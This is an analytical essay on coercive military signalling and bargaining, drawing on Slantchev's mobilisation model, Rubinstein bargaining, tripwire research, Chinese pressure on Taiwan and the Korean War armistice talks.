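In the first case, war would lower the challenger's payoff by 0.35. Such a challenger is unlikely to mobilise heavily, so the defender mobilises only 0.07. A challenger can then make the defender give up by mobilising 0.33. Every challenger that values the territory at 0.33 or more does this, and the rest do not mobilise. The defender therefore has a 33% chance of keeping the territory and a 67% chance of surrendering it, and war never occurs.

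Challengers that mobilise but value the territory at only 0.33 to 0.42 are bluffing, and would retreat if the defender stood firm. The defender knows that they make up 13% of the challengers that mobilise. But the other 87% would attack, and the defender would win less than one such war in five. Its average loss from those wars would cancel out what it gained by calling the bluffs, so it gives up. It could have kept every bluffer away by mobilising about 0.28 at the start, but that would have cost more than it was worth.

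This differs from Fearon's result because the signal here is expensive even for a state that is willing to fight. A resolved challenger has no reason to mobilise more than it takes to make the defender give up, and some bluffers can afford to mobilise that much too. Bluffing is possible only for a challenger that would suffer badly in a war, because the defender would have armed more heavily against a more dangerous one.

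In the model these bluffs always succeed, which isn't very realistic. Slantchev thinks this is probably because the defender has no secrets of its own. If the challenger were also unsure of the defender's resolve, it might bluff against a defender that was ready to fight.

### More force and the risk of war

In Slantchev's second case, war would cost the challenger only 0.01, and the defender mobilises 0.25. Challengers that value the territory at less than 0.36 do not mobilise. Those that value it at 0.55 or more mobilise 0.50 and get the territory without fighting. Those in between mobilise less than 0.50 and go to war. The risk of war is 19% at the outset and 30% once the challenger has mobilised.

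The defender has more than three times the forces it had in the first case, yet it now faces a risk of war, where before there was none. Much of that risk comes from facing a more dangerous opponent, but more arms can also raise the risk against the same opponent. With very few forces, the defender would give up whenever the challenger mobilised, but with forces of 0.25 it may have to fight. To deter every possible challenger it would need about 0.8, which is more than the territory is worth to it.

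A challenger's determination has a similarly uneven effect. In earlier models, where the odds of winning were fixed, a state that expected more from war got better terms but ran a greater risk of fighting. In this model, moderately determined challengers fight, while the most determined get the territory peacefully because they are willing to pay for an overwhelming force.

A challenger that values the territory at exactly 0.5 shows how both sides can become stuck. If the defender knew this value, it would spend 0.37 on mobilisation and the challenger would stay at home. Before mobilising, the defender would rather have surrendered the territory than fought for it. Once it has mobilised, its threat to fight is credible, because surrendering would waste the full 0.37, whereas fighting would leave it only about 0.05 worse off on average.

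The defender mobilises only 0.25 because it doesn't know how much the challenger values the territory. To make the defender back down, the challenger would have to mobilise about 0.50, which is all the territory is worth to it. It does better to fight with a force of about 0.10, which gives it a 29% chance of winning. That chance is worth about 0.14, and the total cost is about 0.11. The defender can work out the challenger's exact value from the size of this force, but it still stands firm because it will probably win.

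This war happens after the private information has been revealed, partly because the model gives all of the territory to one side or the other. Real governments could try to divide it at this point. Slantchev acknowledges this and leaves combining mobilisation with real bargaining to later work.

In this example, the challenger needs a force five times as large to win without fighting as it does to fight. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev concludes that token forces are unlikely to coerce anyone, and that powerful states may have to send far more than the stakes seem to justify. Used well, such threats can get a state better terms and lower the risk of war, but they are expensive enough that some leaders may decide fighting is easier.

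The choice of forces can also reveal what a government is unwilling to do. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that drones, precision weapons and an all-volunteer army had made force so cheap for the United States that threatening it no longer proved American resolve. Sechser replies in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that if force were cheap, nobody would doubt that the Americans would use it. Long ground wars are still very expensive, and adversaries know it. When President Obama ruled out sending ground troops to Libya in 2011, Muammar Gaddafi could see how limited the threat was. Sechser's explanation seems better, because the American signal in that case was clear.

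### Warning or preparation?

A state that wants to warn of war takes many of the same steps as one that is about to start it. Slantchev thinks this helps explain why mobilisation makes governments so nervous. The carrier that Washington sent towards Korea during the *Pueblo* crisis was similarly ambiguous. An opponent that mistakes real preparations for a warning may hold out for better terms until the attack comes. If it wrongly concludes that an attack is coming, it may mobilise in response, or even attack first if it sees an advantage.

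China's military activity around Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, is hard to interpret. When activity rises, analysts tend to look for a provocation by Taipei or Washington. In *Taiwan*, a January 2026 article in The Strategist, Attrill tested this explanation against the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's data for all of 2025 and found little to support it.

Chinese military aircraft or ships were detected around Taiwan on every day of the year except 12 and 13 November. Activity fell during typhoons, Chinese holidays and a major Communist Party meeting. It did not noticeably fall before Taiwan's recall elections in July and August, although restraint might have helped the Kuomintang, which Beijing was thought to favour. The year's two big named exercises, Strait Thunder and Justice Mission, both followed quiet periods. Attrill concludes that most of the activity is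 rehearsal for the use of force, on Beijing's own timetable, and that officials often present exercises they had already planned as responses to outside events.

This evidence is stronger on the timing of exercises than on their purpose. A government could follow a training calendar and still want its exercises to frighten Taiwan, and the data would look much the same. Analysts disagree about Justice Mission, which simulated a blockade of Taiwan's main ports at the end of December. Reed, Connell and Walberg note in *Creeping Closer* that Chinese state media called it partly a response to an $11.1 billion American arms package announced two weeks earlier. Attrill argues that such a complex operation could hardly have been a reaction to events in the preceding days, but two weeks would have allowed more time to prepare.

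The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025* (2025) treats the exercise as a coercive signal meant to weaken Taiwan's morale and deter its leaders. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations* suggests instead that China chose the unusual December date to test whether its forces were ready at the end of their training year. Both could be right. State of the Strait's *Explaining the sudden lull in PLA flights near Taiwan*, from the newsletter for which the institute collected Attrill's data, describes large exercises as both political signals and operational preparation.

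If Slantchev is right about mobilisation, Beijing's intentions matter less than this debate suggests. Rehearsals that make a blockade more likely to succeed improve China's prospects in a war. Taiwan can then expect a worse outcome if it refuses a demand, even if Beijing did not intend the rehearsals as a message.

In the autumn of 2026, China's air activity around Taiwan suggested that pressure was easing, while its naval activity suggested that pressure was growing. Chinese aircraft flew 232 sorties around Taiwan in October, down from 318 a year earlier and 543 in October 2024, according to *Five Patrols, One Typhoon* (Connell, 2026). Yet at one point in early November, China had more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region.

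A Taiwanese security official quoted in AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) compared China's unannounced military activity to a robber pointing a gun at a bank teller from inside a coat pocket. The official thought Beijing wanted to pressure Taiwan and other governments before a summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to meet. Beijing said its aircraft carrier was on a routine exercise. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, judges that the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise.

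Whether a concession could have achieved anything depends on why the ships were there. If they were following a training schedule, Taiwan would have gained nothing by offering Beijing something before the summit, since the ships would have left when the training ended. If they were there to intimidate, Taiwan still had to guess what Beijing wanted in return for withdrawing them, because China never announced the drill and so never stated a demand.

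## Does a force held steady during talks give leverage?

Slantchev's model ends soon after both sides have mobilised, when one of them attacks or gives way. Many real negotiations only get going at about that point, and they may continue for another year after the troops have arrived and the other side knows how many there are. In June 2026, American officials planned to keep their forces around Iran at the same level during talks. It isn't obvious what such a plan gains, since the troops do nothing new as the talks go on.

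### What a withdrawal gives away

Holding a force steady during talks can preserve leverage that a withdrawal would give away. In the basic case, where war costs each side 0.1, the bargaining range gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. Suppose A brings some troops home during the talks, as a goodwill gesture or to save money, and its chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The range drops to 0.4–0.6, though B has conceded nothing in return. B would have accepted a demand for 0.65 before the withdrawal, but would now prefer war.

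The expectation of a withdrawal can do the same damage. If B believes that A's troops will go home in the spring, it has a reason to turn down 0.6 in the winter and wait for the better range. The United States put Hanoi in this position from 1969 by withdrawing troops without getting concessions in return, and Kissinger thought the allies had made a similar mistake in Korea in 1951. If A can convince B that its forces will stay, B has nothing to gain by stalling, because a breakdown next year would leave it no better off than one today.

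A can also withdraw in exchange for concessions, but only up to a limit. Suppose the two sides agree that A gets 0.65, and A's withdrawal then lowers its chance of winning a war to 0.5. B keeps 0.35 under the agreement but could now expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, so it has reason to reopen the deal. If the agreement had given A 0.6 or less, B would have no such reason. A therefore can't secure much more by agreeing to withdraw its army than it could defend without that army, unless it can credibly threaten to send it back.

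### What holding steady costs

The obvious objection is that B has already taken A's troops into account. If B still refuses A's terms, an unchanged posture gives it no new reason to reconsider.

B still learns something from a force held steady, each time A pays for another month abroad instead of bringing its army home. Quek calls this an instalment cost, and found that such costs persuade only when they are high. B probably learns very little from a posture cheap enough to hold for years, and A may not be able to afford a persuasive one for the length of the talks.

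Keeping troops in place during talks can also cost more than the bargaining advantage they protect. Withdrawing them would lower both ends of the bargaining range by 0.1, so if keeping them there costs A 0.01 a month, ten months of talks use up the whole amount. Readiness also declines because ships need maintenance and crews need rest, even when the number deployed stays the same. Slantchev accepts that peace may require armed forces that are "both costly and unused", but a government can sustain them only for so long.

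Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out who gains from delay. Two players take turns to propose how to split a pie. A player who rejects an offer makes the next one, but by then the pie is worth less to both of them. Their discount factors measure how much less. With a factor of 0.9, a deal one round from now is worth 90% of the same deal today. If *d*(1) is the first proposer's factor and *d*(2) the other player's, and neither makes threats that it would not carry out, the first proposer gets this share of the pie:

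(1 − *d*(2)) / (1 − *d*(1) × *d*(2))

Here A and B divide the 0.2 they save by not fighting, and A adds its share of this surplus to the 0.5 it could expect from a war. Suppose A's discount factor is 0.9, B's is 0.8, and A proposes first. A's share of the surplus is then 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71, so A ends with 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.2, or about 0.64 of the prize. If the factors are swapped, A's share falls to 0.1 / 0.28, or about 0.36, and A ends with about 0.57 of the prize.

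B accepts in the first case because waiting would gain it nothing. If B refused, it would make the next offer and would have to give A 90% of 0.714, or 0.643, for A to accept. B would keep 0.357 of the surplus one round later, which is worth 0.8 × 0.357 = 0.286 today, the same as A's current offer.

| A's discount factor | B's discount factor | A's share of the prize if A proposes first | A's share if B proposes first |
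|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

A has the same army in every row. It gains only 0.01 or 0.02 from making the first offer, but about 0.07 from swapping patience with the other side.

The leverage A gets from a steady force depends largely on which side the force makes less patient. A blockade mostly makes B less patient, but a division waiting in barracks near B's border may mostly make A less patient, because A is paying for it. The division could still hurt B more if B has to keep its reservists away from their jobs until the division leaves.

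Rubinstein also solved a version in which each player loses a fixed amount per round. The player with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the surplus. If each round costs A 0.01 and B 0.005, A gets only 0.005 of the surplus when it proposes first, and so ends with 0.505. If the costs are reversed, A gets the entire surplus and ends with 0.7. A difference of half a percent of the prize shouldn't be expected to matter this much in a real negotiation, but the example illustrates why A has to consider B's costs as well as its own when judging a posture.

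In both versions the players agree at once, which rarely happens in a crisis. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, changed one assumption by letting the players' actions in each round without agreement affect what they earn in that round. If the players are patient enough, they may then delay agreement even though both are fully rational and fully informed. This seems closer to a crisis, where each side has to decide what its forces will do between meetings. Real people also depart from the formula. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that the results depended on learning and fairness as well as rational calculation, and that players tended to refuse lopsided offers. The figures of 0.64 and 0.57 are therefore a better guide to who gains from delay than to how much they gain.

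### When the balance is shifting

So far A has been able to choose whether the balance changes, but often it can't because B is growing richer or building new weapons. Fearon's commitment problem then arises. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell showed that, roughly, a side may prefer to fight now if its prospects will soon fall by more than the total surplus from avoiding war.

The surplus in the basic case is 0.2. If A expects its chance of winning to fall by less than that, say from 0.6 to 0.5, the two can still settle, because any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6 is acceptable to both sides before and after the shift. If A expects its chance to fall to 0.3, the future range will be 0.2–0.4. A could then keep at most 0.4, but it could get 0.5 by fighting today. B would promise to leave A with 0.5 permanently, but A would have no good reason to believe it. B might still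 avoid war by giving A a larger share in the meantime, which is easier if the shift is slow.

A concession can itself shift the balance of power. In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, apparently because it feared that losing them would make his next demand harder to resist. A demand that one side pull back its forces before a final agreement creates the same difficulty, and this was roughly the obstacle between the United States and Iran in September 2026.

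Holding forces steady eases the problem when the forces are what would otherwise shift, and when each side can see what the other has. But the balance can shift even if one side's force stays the same. Suppose A has 60,000 troops, B has 40,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. A's chance is 0.6. If B adds 20,000 troops during the talks, A's chance falls to 0.5, just as it could if A had withdrawn troops. To keep its chance at 0.6, A would need 90,000. A freeze that binds only A therefore gives B good reason to stall. Even a freeze that binds both sides can't prevent shifts caused by economic growth or a secret weapons programme.

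### The evidence from tripwires

Scholars have argued more about small garrisons on an ally's soil than about any other steady posture. These garrisons exist to deter attacks, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a steady force helps win concessions. They do help show whether troops that stay in place affect an opponent's decisions.

A tripwire is a force too small to change who would win a local battle. Schelling's example was West Berlin, where 7,000 American troops could not have stopped the Red Army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and he thought their deaths would tie the American government's hands by making it impossible to stay out of the fighting.

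In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue that tripwire forces rarely work, because soldiers' deaths don't necessarily force a government to fight. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew without a public backlash. In the autumn of 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers, killing 126 men. President Roosevelt did not retaliate, and naval recruitment fell by 15%.

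An attacker that expects a response may still hope to seize the territory and dig in before help arrives. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours.

Reiter and Poast also use archives opened since Schelling wrote to argue that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin, so the garrison had no planned attack to deter. But a government has little reason to plan an attack it already considers far too dangerous, and the garrison may have been part of the danger.

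Their best case is Korea, which resembles the withdrawal example. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000 and estimated the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated that 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion and insisted that it be quick, so that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses".

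Reiter and Poast don't claim that the withdrawal was either sufficient or necessary for the war. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists had won in China. Another explanation is Secretary of State Dean Acheson's speech of January 1950, which appeared to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. But Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen", and Stalin still worried that the United States would intervene. The remaining troops failed to deter him, even though the United States did intervene, as their presence had implied it would.

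The other case in *The Truth About Tripwires* is less convincing. Reiter and Poast think a large British force in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred Germany. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the German war plan, did write in 1912 that the march through Belgium would be very difficult if the English army was there. But Belgium was neutral and Britain had sent no troops there, and if it had, Europe would have differed in other ways too.

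Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward asked whether a garrison makes the American public more willing to fight. For a preliminary experiment, which they described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), they recruited 1,200 people online and showed each of them five pairs of imaginary invasions. They varied fifteen features at random, which let them estimate the effect of each on support for American intervention:

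| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of American troops in the country | No troops | About +3 |
| A few thousand American troops | No troops | About +3 |
| An alliance treaty | No treaty | About +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | About −15 |
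| Several thousand American casualties | Several hundred | About −8 |
| More than 10,000 American casualties | Several hundred | About −17 |

Nobody had attacked the American troops in these scenarios, a serious limitation because the theory depends on their deaths. Musgrave and Ward addressed this in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), where attacks on the troops raised support for escalation only modestly, and more from a desire for revenge than from concern for America's reputation. Their published article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), concludes that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts assume. But surveys can't recreate the mood after a real massacre, and a president might respond for reasons other than public opinion. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues instead that even a small force constrains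 a government, through nationalism.

Allies may judge a garrison differently from enemies. For *Trivial Tripwires?* (2022), Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg surveyed defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe about four kinds of American support: tripwires, forces able to fight, temporary shows of force, and forces offshore. The experts felt safest with forces able to fight, such as those at a permanent base. Mastro, in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, replies that this may not hold in Asia, and that how capable a deployment is depends on what the enemy has. By that measure, a force held steady becomes less capable as the other side arms. Ordinary citizens may not share the experts' view. For *Credibility in crises* (2024), Sukin and Lanoszka ran a survey experiment in five Eastern European countries just after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Respondents tended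 to prefer economic sanctions and public statements, partly because these helped to manage the risk of escalation.

In an earlier article, *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg suggested that drones and ship-based air defences might reassure allies better than vulnerable ground troops, because a president would be less tempted to withdraw them in a crisis. Schelling wanted soldiers to be in danger because that made the promise to defend an ally believable. But if the danger also makes a government more likely to bring them home, an opponent has less reason to believe the posture will stay the same.

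All this suggests that a steady force gives leverage mainly when it is large enough to affect who would win a war, or how quickly. A force that large keeps the bargaining range from shifting towards the opponent. A small force that is there only to show commitment seems to give much less leverage.

### Easing the pressure first

A government can also reduce the pressure in the hope that its opponent will do the same. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares the signals that reassurance and coercion require. A state that wants to reassure its opponent tries to convince it that their aims are largely compatible, whereas a coercive state tries to show that their aims clash and that it would fight.

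Yoder argues that reassurance is usually harder than showing resolve. A government willing to fight loses nothing by making it harder to back down, and extra troops will be useful if war comes. Cutting forces makes even an entirely peaceful state more vulnerable, including to third countries, so peaceful states often make only small gestures, which a hostile state can easily copy.

Shifting power makes it harder to judge a state's intentions from its good behavior. When a rising state threatens to fight, its opponent can expect it to become more willing to do so as it grows stronger. But a rising state that cooperates may only be waiting until it is strong enough to stop. American observers had this difficulty with China in the early 2000s, because a hostile China would also have cooperated while it was weak.

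Motives are also harder to read. A state making demands wants its opponent to know which issue it cares about most, so that it gets concessions there. A hostile state trying to seem harmless will blame its aggression on some minor local grievance, as Nazi Germany did when it said it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans.

Coercion needs assurances as well as threats, and holding forces steady may serve both well. If A adds troops while B is considering an offer, B may conclude that A will attack even if it accepts. If A withdraws troops, B may stop worrying about an attack.

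In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known plan for being the first to ease pressure. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invites the opponent to respond. The opponent must be able to check that the step has happened. If the opponent responds in kind, the next step can be larger, and if it tries to take advantage, the government resists firmly. Osgood wanted the steps to continue for some time even without a response, because a suspicious opponent would probably take the first few for tricks.

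Under Osgood's plan, the United States would keep the forces that support its bargaining position, namely its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons and enough conventional forces to meet an attack. It would also spread its concessions across different areas. In the basic case, A would take steps that make B less afraid but leave A's chance of winning close to 0.6. The plan is therefore compatible with holding the main forces steady, and conflicts mainly with the idea that every concession must wait for one in return.

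On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and on 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them.

Kennedy risked very little when he suspended atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, so the test-ban treaty that followed is weaker evidence for Osgood's method than it looks. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, and it kept testing underground. Khrushchev had agreed to host the test-ban talks before Kennedy announced the suspension, and both governments were still shaken by the Cuban missile crisis. The suspension may have helped convince Khrushchev that Kennedy was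 serious, but much of the agreement was already within reach.

Mikhail Gorbachev made a larger concession for less return when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, including underground ones, from 6 August 1985. He extended the moratorium several times, but the Reagan administration refused to join. It pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests, doubted that it could verify a ban, and wanted to keep testing its own new weapons. It may also have suspected Gorbachev's motives, since a test ban would have hampered research on the X-ray laser, a proposed missile defence powered by nuclear explosions. This fits Yoder's point about ambiguous motives, because the same offer could have come from a leader who wanted to end the arms race or from one who wanted to stop an American programme.

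The bigger difference from 1963 was probably what Washington wanted. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a limited test ban, so a gesture could help them reach it. Reagan did not want to stop testing, and Gorbachev's moratorium gave him no strong reason to, because the United States could keep testing whether or not the Soviet Union did. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after nearly nineteen months.

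## Did easing military pressure prolong the Korean armistice talks?

The talks that ended the Korean War opened on 10 July 1951 and continued, with two long breaks, until 27 July 1953. The United Nations Command, the American-led coalition defending South Korea, negotiated with China and North Korea while the armies went on fighting. Kissinger argued in the 1950s that the Americans had caused much of the delay by halting their major offensives when the talks began, because this removed China's reason to settle.

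Kissinger saw the debate over Korea as another example of the American habit of thinking only in terms of total victory, which left little room for a limited offensive to get better terms.

Vice Admiral C. Turner Joy, who led the UN Command's delegation until May 1952, made the same charge in *How Communists Negotiate* (1955). He wrote that force was "the only logic the Communists truly understand", a line political scientist Eric Min quotes in *Words of War* (2025).

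In terms of Rubinstein's model, the charge is that the halt made China more patient. Delay no longer meant losing men and ground every week, and it could even help the Chinese if they used the time to dig in.

### Why the advance stopped

China entered armistice talks after very heavy losses. *Asian Communist Employment of Negotiations as a Political Tactic* (Cohen and Hunter, 1966), a CIA study written during the Vietnam War, puts Chinese and North Korean casualties at 221,000 between 21 April and 16 June 1951, in two failed offensives and the counterattack that followed. On 23 June, Jacob Malik, the Soviet delegate to the United Nations, called for ceasefire talks. He left out China's earlier demands that the United States withdraw from Taiwan and that Beijing get a seat at the UN.

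Mao then used the lull to rebuild his forces. By the time the talks opened, the Chinese had replaced the men they had lost and improved their stocks of artillery and small arms. Chinese leaders already knew that a pause could help an army recover. The previous winter, Premier Zhou Enlai had turned down a ceasefire on the grounds that it would give the UN forces "a breathing spell".

This fits what Kissinger and Joy said, but the timing weakens their argument. The UN Command's ground advance ended on 11 June, twelve days before Malik's speech. In May the National Security Council had decided to settle for a South Korea with a defensible border near the 38th parallel, the pre-war boundary, and by June the army held a line ten to twenty miles north of the parallel along most of the front. Washington stopped because it had what it wanted, and going further would have needed more troops.

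The order that Kissinger and Joy objected to came a little later. General Matthew Ridgway, the UN commander, recalled in his memoirs that with a ceasefire "faintly visible on the horizon" he felt he should minimize losses, so he told his commanders there would be no major offensives. According to Rollinson's *1950-51 Korean War Kaesong Negotiations, Ill Fated* (1997), both sides expected the talks to last three to six weeks. A pause of that length would have conceded much less than a two-year pause.

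Ridgway did not agree to a ceasefire. The delegations accepted at the start that fighting would continue everywhere except in agreed neutral zones. The Communist side wanted a ceasefire before it discussed anything else, and Joy refused. The Diplomat's *The Long Road to the Korean War Armistice* (2018) explains that Joy saw the demand as a trap, because a ceasefire would have let the Chinese and North Koreans prolong the talks for as long as they liked while their armies recovered.

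The fighting also stayed fierce by most standards, even though the UN Command gave up large offensives. Almost half of the UN Command's fifty deadliest days came after the talks began, as did half of China's casualties.

Outside pressure for talks may have made a long negotiation likely regardless of Ridgway's orders. India and the UN secretary-general had been pressing for talks since the first months of the war, but neither side wanted to look as if it needed them. In June 1951 Mao wrote that China should wait for the other side to ask. Ridgway's invitation, after almost a week of drafting in Washington, began "I am informed that you may wish a meeting". Joy still thought it was a mistake for the Americans to make the first direct appeal, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *How Communists Negotiate*. Min argues that Malik's speech gave both governments political cover to start talking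 before they had fought long enough to form similar expectations about how the war would end. If so, they began without a bargaining range that both could recognise.

### From the August break to the thirty-day offer

The Communist side made one of its largest concessions during the quiet weeks of summer. It had demanded a truce line on the 38th parallel, while the UN Command wanted one well to the north. By 22 August the two sides were close to agreeing on a line based on where their armies stood, according to *The Korean War Truce Talks* (Boose, 2000). The concession is hard to explain if the halt had removed China's reason to bargain, although the losses of May were still recent.

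The Communist delegation then broke off the talks, falsely accusing UN aircraft of violating the neutral zone. Boose thinks China wanted time to review its strategy and consider a new offensive. Min thinks China wanted to show its displeasure over the 38th parallel and counter press reports that it kept backing down.

The UN Command went back on the attack with a series of limited ground offensives. By 23 October it had pushed the front about ten miles north and inflicted far heavier losses than it suffered. General James Van Fleet, who commanded the American ground army, reported on 12 September that the enemy "will want peace before winter". The talks resumed on 25 October, and the Communist side accepted the line of contact in principle.

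This is probably the best evidence for Kissinger and Joy's view. Ridgway believed that the attacks had brought the other side back to the talks, and Boose finds some evidence that he was right. The Chinese had also finished their review and decided against a major offensive, but the autumn's losses may well have influenced that decision.

Ridgway now wanted to keep up the military pressure. He proposed setting the truce line wherever the armies stood on the day they signed, because fixing it earlier would make further offensives pointless. Washington expected an armistice soon and did not want to seem to be delaying it over minor details. Ridgway protested strongly, but on 13 November he followed orders and had his delegation offer to accept the current front as the truce line if the two sides settled everything else within thirty days. They agreed on the line on 27 November.

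For those thirty days, the UN Command could not take any ground that an armistice would let it keep. The Chinese could reinforce their positions and bring up supplies, as Joy had feared they would. The thirty days ended without an armistice, and the Chinese line had become much harder to attack. Kissinger's criticism therefore seems stronger for November than for July. In July the Americans had stopped at a line they were content with, and they could resume attacking, as they did in the autumn. The November terms let the Chinese side, which had more to gain from delay, stall for a month with little military risk.

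Each side also believed, with some reason, that the other was stalling. Chinese and Soviet documents show that China entered the talks intending to stall while it strengthened its positions. But two senior American officials, Omar Bradley and Charles Bohlen, concluded on a visit to Korea in late 1951 that the war was going well and there was no hurry to settle. They wanted to keep talking mainly to satisfy America's allies. In November Mao complained to Stalin that "the Americans are dragging out the negotiations".

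### What the transcripts reveal

Min compared what the delegates said over the whole two years of talks with what had recently happened at the front, to see whether fighting usually made them more serious, which a single autumn can't establish.

To measure the fighting, Min photographed 1,102 daily reports by the UN Command's operations staff and counted the standard words they used for gaining ground ("advance"), losing it ("withdraw") and staying put ("no change"). The reports also list the UN Command's casualties. Min had no accurate daily casualty figures for the other side, so he used the number of prisoners the UN Command processed, which is a rough substitute. The reports account for about 190,000 prisoners, while South Korean estimates put the Communist dead at almost 480,000, and about 18% of the reports give no prisoner count.

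For the talks, Min used the full transcripts of 713 meetings, about 7,000 pages. The analysis went as follows:

1. Min split long statements into segments of 300 words.
2. Min read 800 segments, 400 from each delegation, and marked each as sincere or insincere. A sincere segment only discusses concrete points on the agenda, even if it disagrees about them. An insincere one contains open hostility or obstinacy.
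3. Most of the marked segments went to train a random forest, a statistical model that combines many simple decision trees. It counts how often each of 1,120 common terms appears and mostly ignores word order.
4. The model then classified the remaining 15,000 or so segments, and Min combined the results into one label for each statement.

A UN delegate who compared two of his side's proposals for the truce line in November 1951 counts as sincere, but a Communist delegate who told the Americans in June 1952 to "pack up forthwith all your nonsense" about screening prisoners does not.

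Min writes that the model did well on marked segments it had not been trained on, but the chapter gives no accuracy figure. The model classed 61% of 13,526 statements as sincere. Its labels do match what historians know about the talks. Staff officers, who met in smaller and less formal sessions, were labeled sincere about 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the UN Command and 36% for the Communist side in full sessions. Of the 24 worst days, 22 included arguments about prisoners.

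"Sincere" here describes the delegates' language, not their intentions. In February 1952 the Communist side nominated the Soviet Union as one of the neutral countries that would supervise the armistice. Soviet pilots were secretly fighting in the war, so this was probably a way to stall, but the model would classify a politely worded nomination as sincere. It did detect the quarrel that followed, when the share of statements about the neutral countries classified as insincere rose from about 59% to 81%.

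Min found that both delegations talked more seriously after heavier fighting. The study covers 473 days of talks and compares each statement with the previous sixty days at the front, with more weight on the latest. For a UN Command statement in a full session, it gives these chances of being sincere:

| Recent movement at the front | Lowest casualties | Highest casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 38% | 54% |
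| Highest | 55% | 70% |

These are the extremes of the whole period, so an ordinary change in the fighting would have made less difference.

When Min analysed the delegations separately, they seemed to respond to different kinds of loss. The UN Command negotiated more sincerely after losing ground, and the Communist side did so after losing more men as prisoners. The finding about prisoners supports Joy's view of what moved his opponents. But the finding about ground suggests that the Americans responded to force too, so a quieter front also relieved them of pressure to compromise.

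The biggest weakness of Min's model is that the controls listed in the chapter do not include the subject under discussion, which changed over the same period as the fighting. The listed controls are winter weather, the 1952 American election, Eisenhower's inauguration, Stalin's death and the type of meeting. From May 1952 the delegates had only prisoners left to argue about, and by then the front hardly moved. Some of the apparent link between a quiet front and angry talk may reflect how bitter the dispute over prisoners was.

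The measure of movement is also cruder than Min's theory. Min expects serious negotiation when the fighting clearly favours one side, but the measure adds gains and losses together, so a week in which each side captured a few hills could score as high as a week in which one side advanced everywhere.

The effect a large offensive would have had is also unclear, because it would have brought both movement and casualties. *Painful Words*, Min's earlier article on the same transcripts, linked more substantive talk to high movement or high casualties "in isolation". The book's highest figure, 70%, is for the two together, but it adds little evidence of its own. All four figures fit a simple rule in which going from the lowest to the highest level multiplies the odds of sincerity by about 1.9 for casualties and about 2.0 for movement. Under this rule, the 70% follows from the other three figures,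 and a model like that can't show whether the two effects interfere with each other.

The broad finding is still plausible, partly because historians had reached a similar one without statistics. *Truce Tent and Fighting Front*, the U.S. Army's official history of the period, describes a definite relationship between the intensity of the fighting and the state of the talks. It concludes that both sides used limited military pressure "with some success" to make the other side more reasonable.

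### The prisoners

More serious talks did not necessarily lead to agreement, and the dispute over prisoners lasted for about seventeen of the twenty-four months of talks. Both sides at first assumed they would exchange all prisoners. But some of the UN Command's prisoners were South Koreans whom the North had forced into its army, and many of the Chinese had earlier served the Nationalists, who now ruled Taiwan. President Truman remembered that after the Second World War the Allies had sent Soviet prisoners home against their will, and that many of them were then imprisoned or killed. In January 1952 the UN Command proposed letting prisoners refuse to return.

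Ridgway had argued against this policy because he feared it would delay an armistice and endanger the UN prisoners in Communist hands. In March the Communist side became more flexible, and Boose thinks it might have accepted some formula if most of the prisoners had wanted to go home. On 19 April the UN Command announced that only 70,000 of more than 170,000 prisoners wanted to return. The Communist delegation replied that it could not even discuss such a figure.

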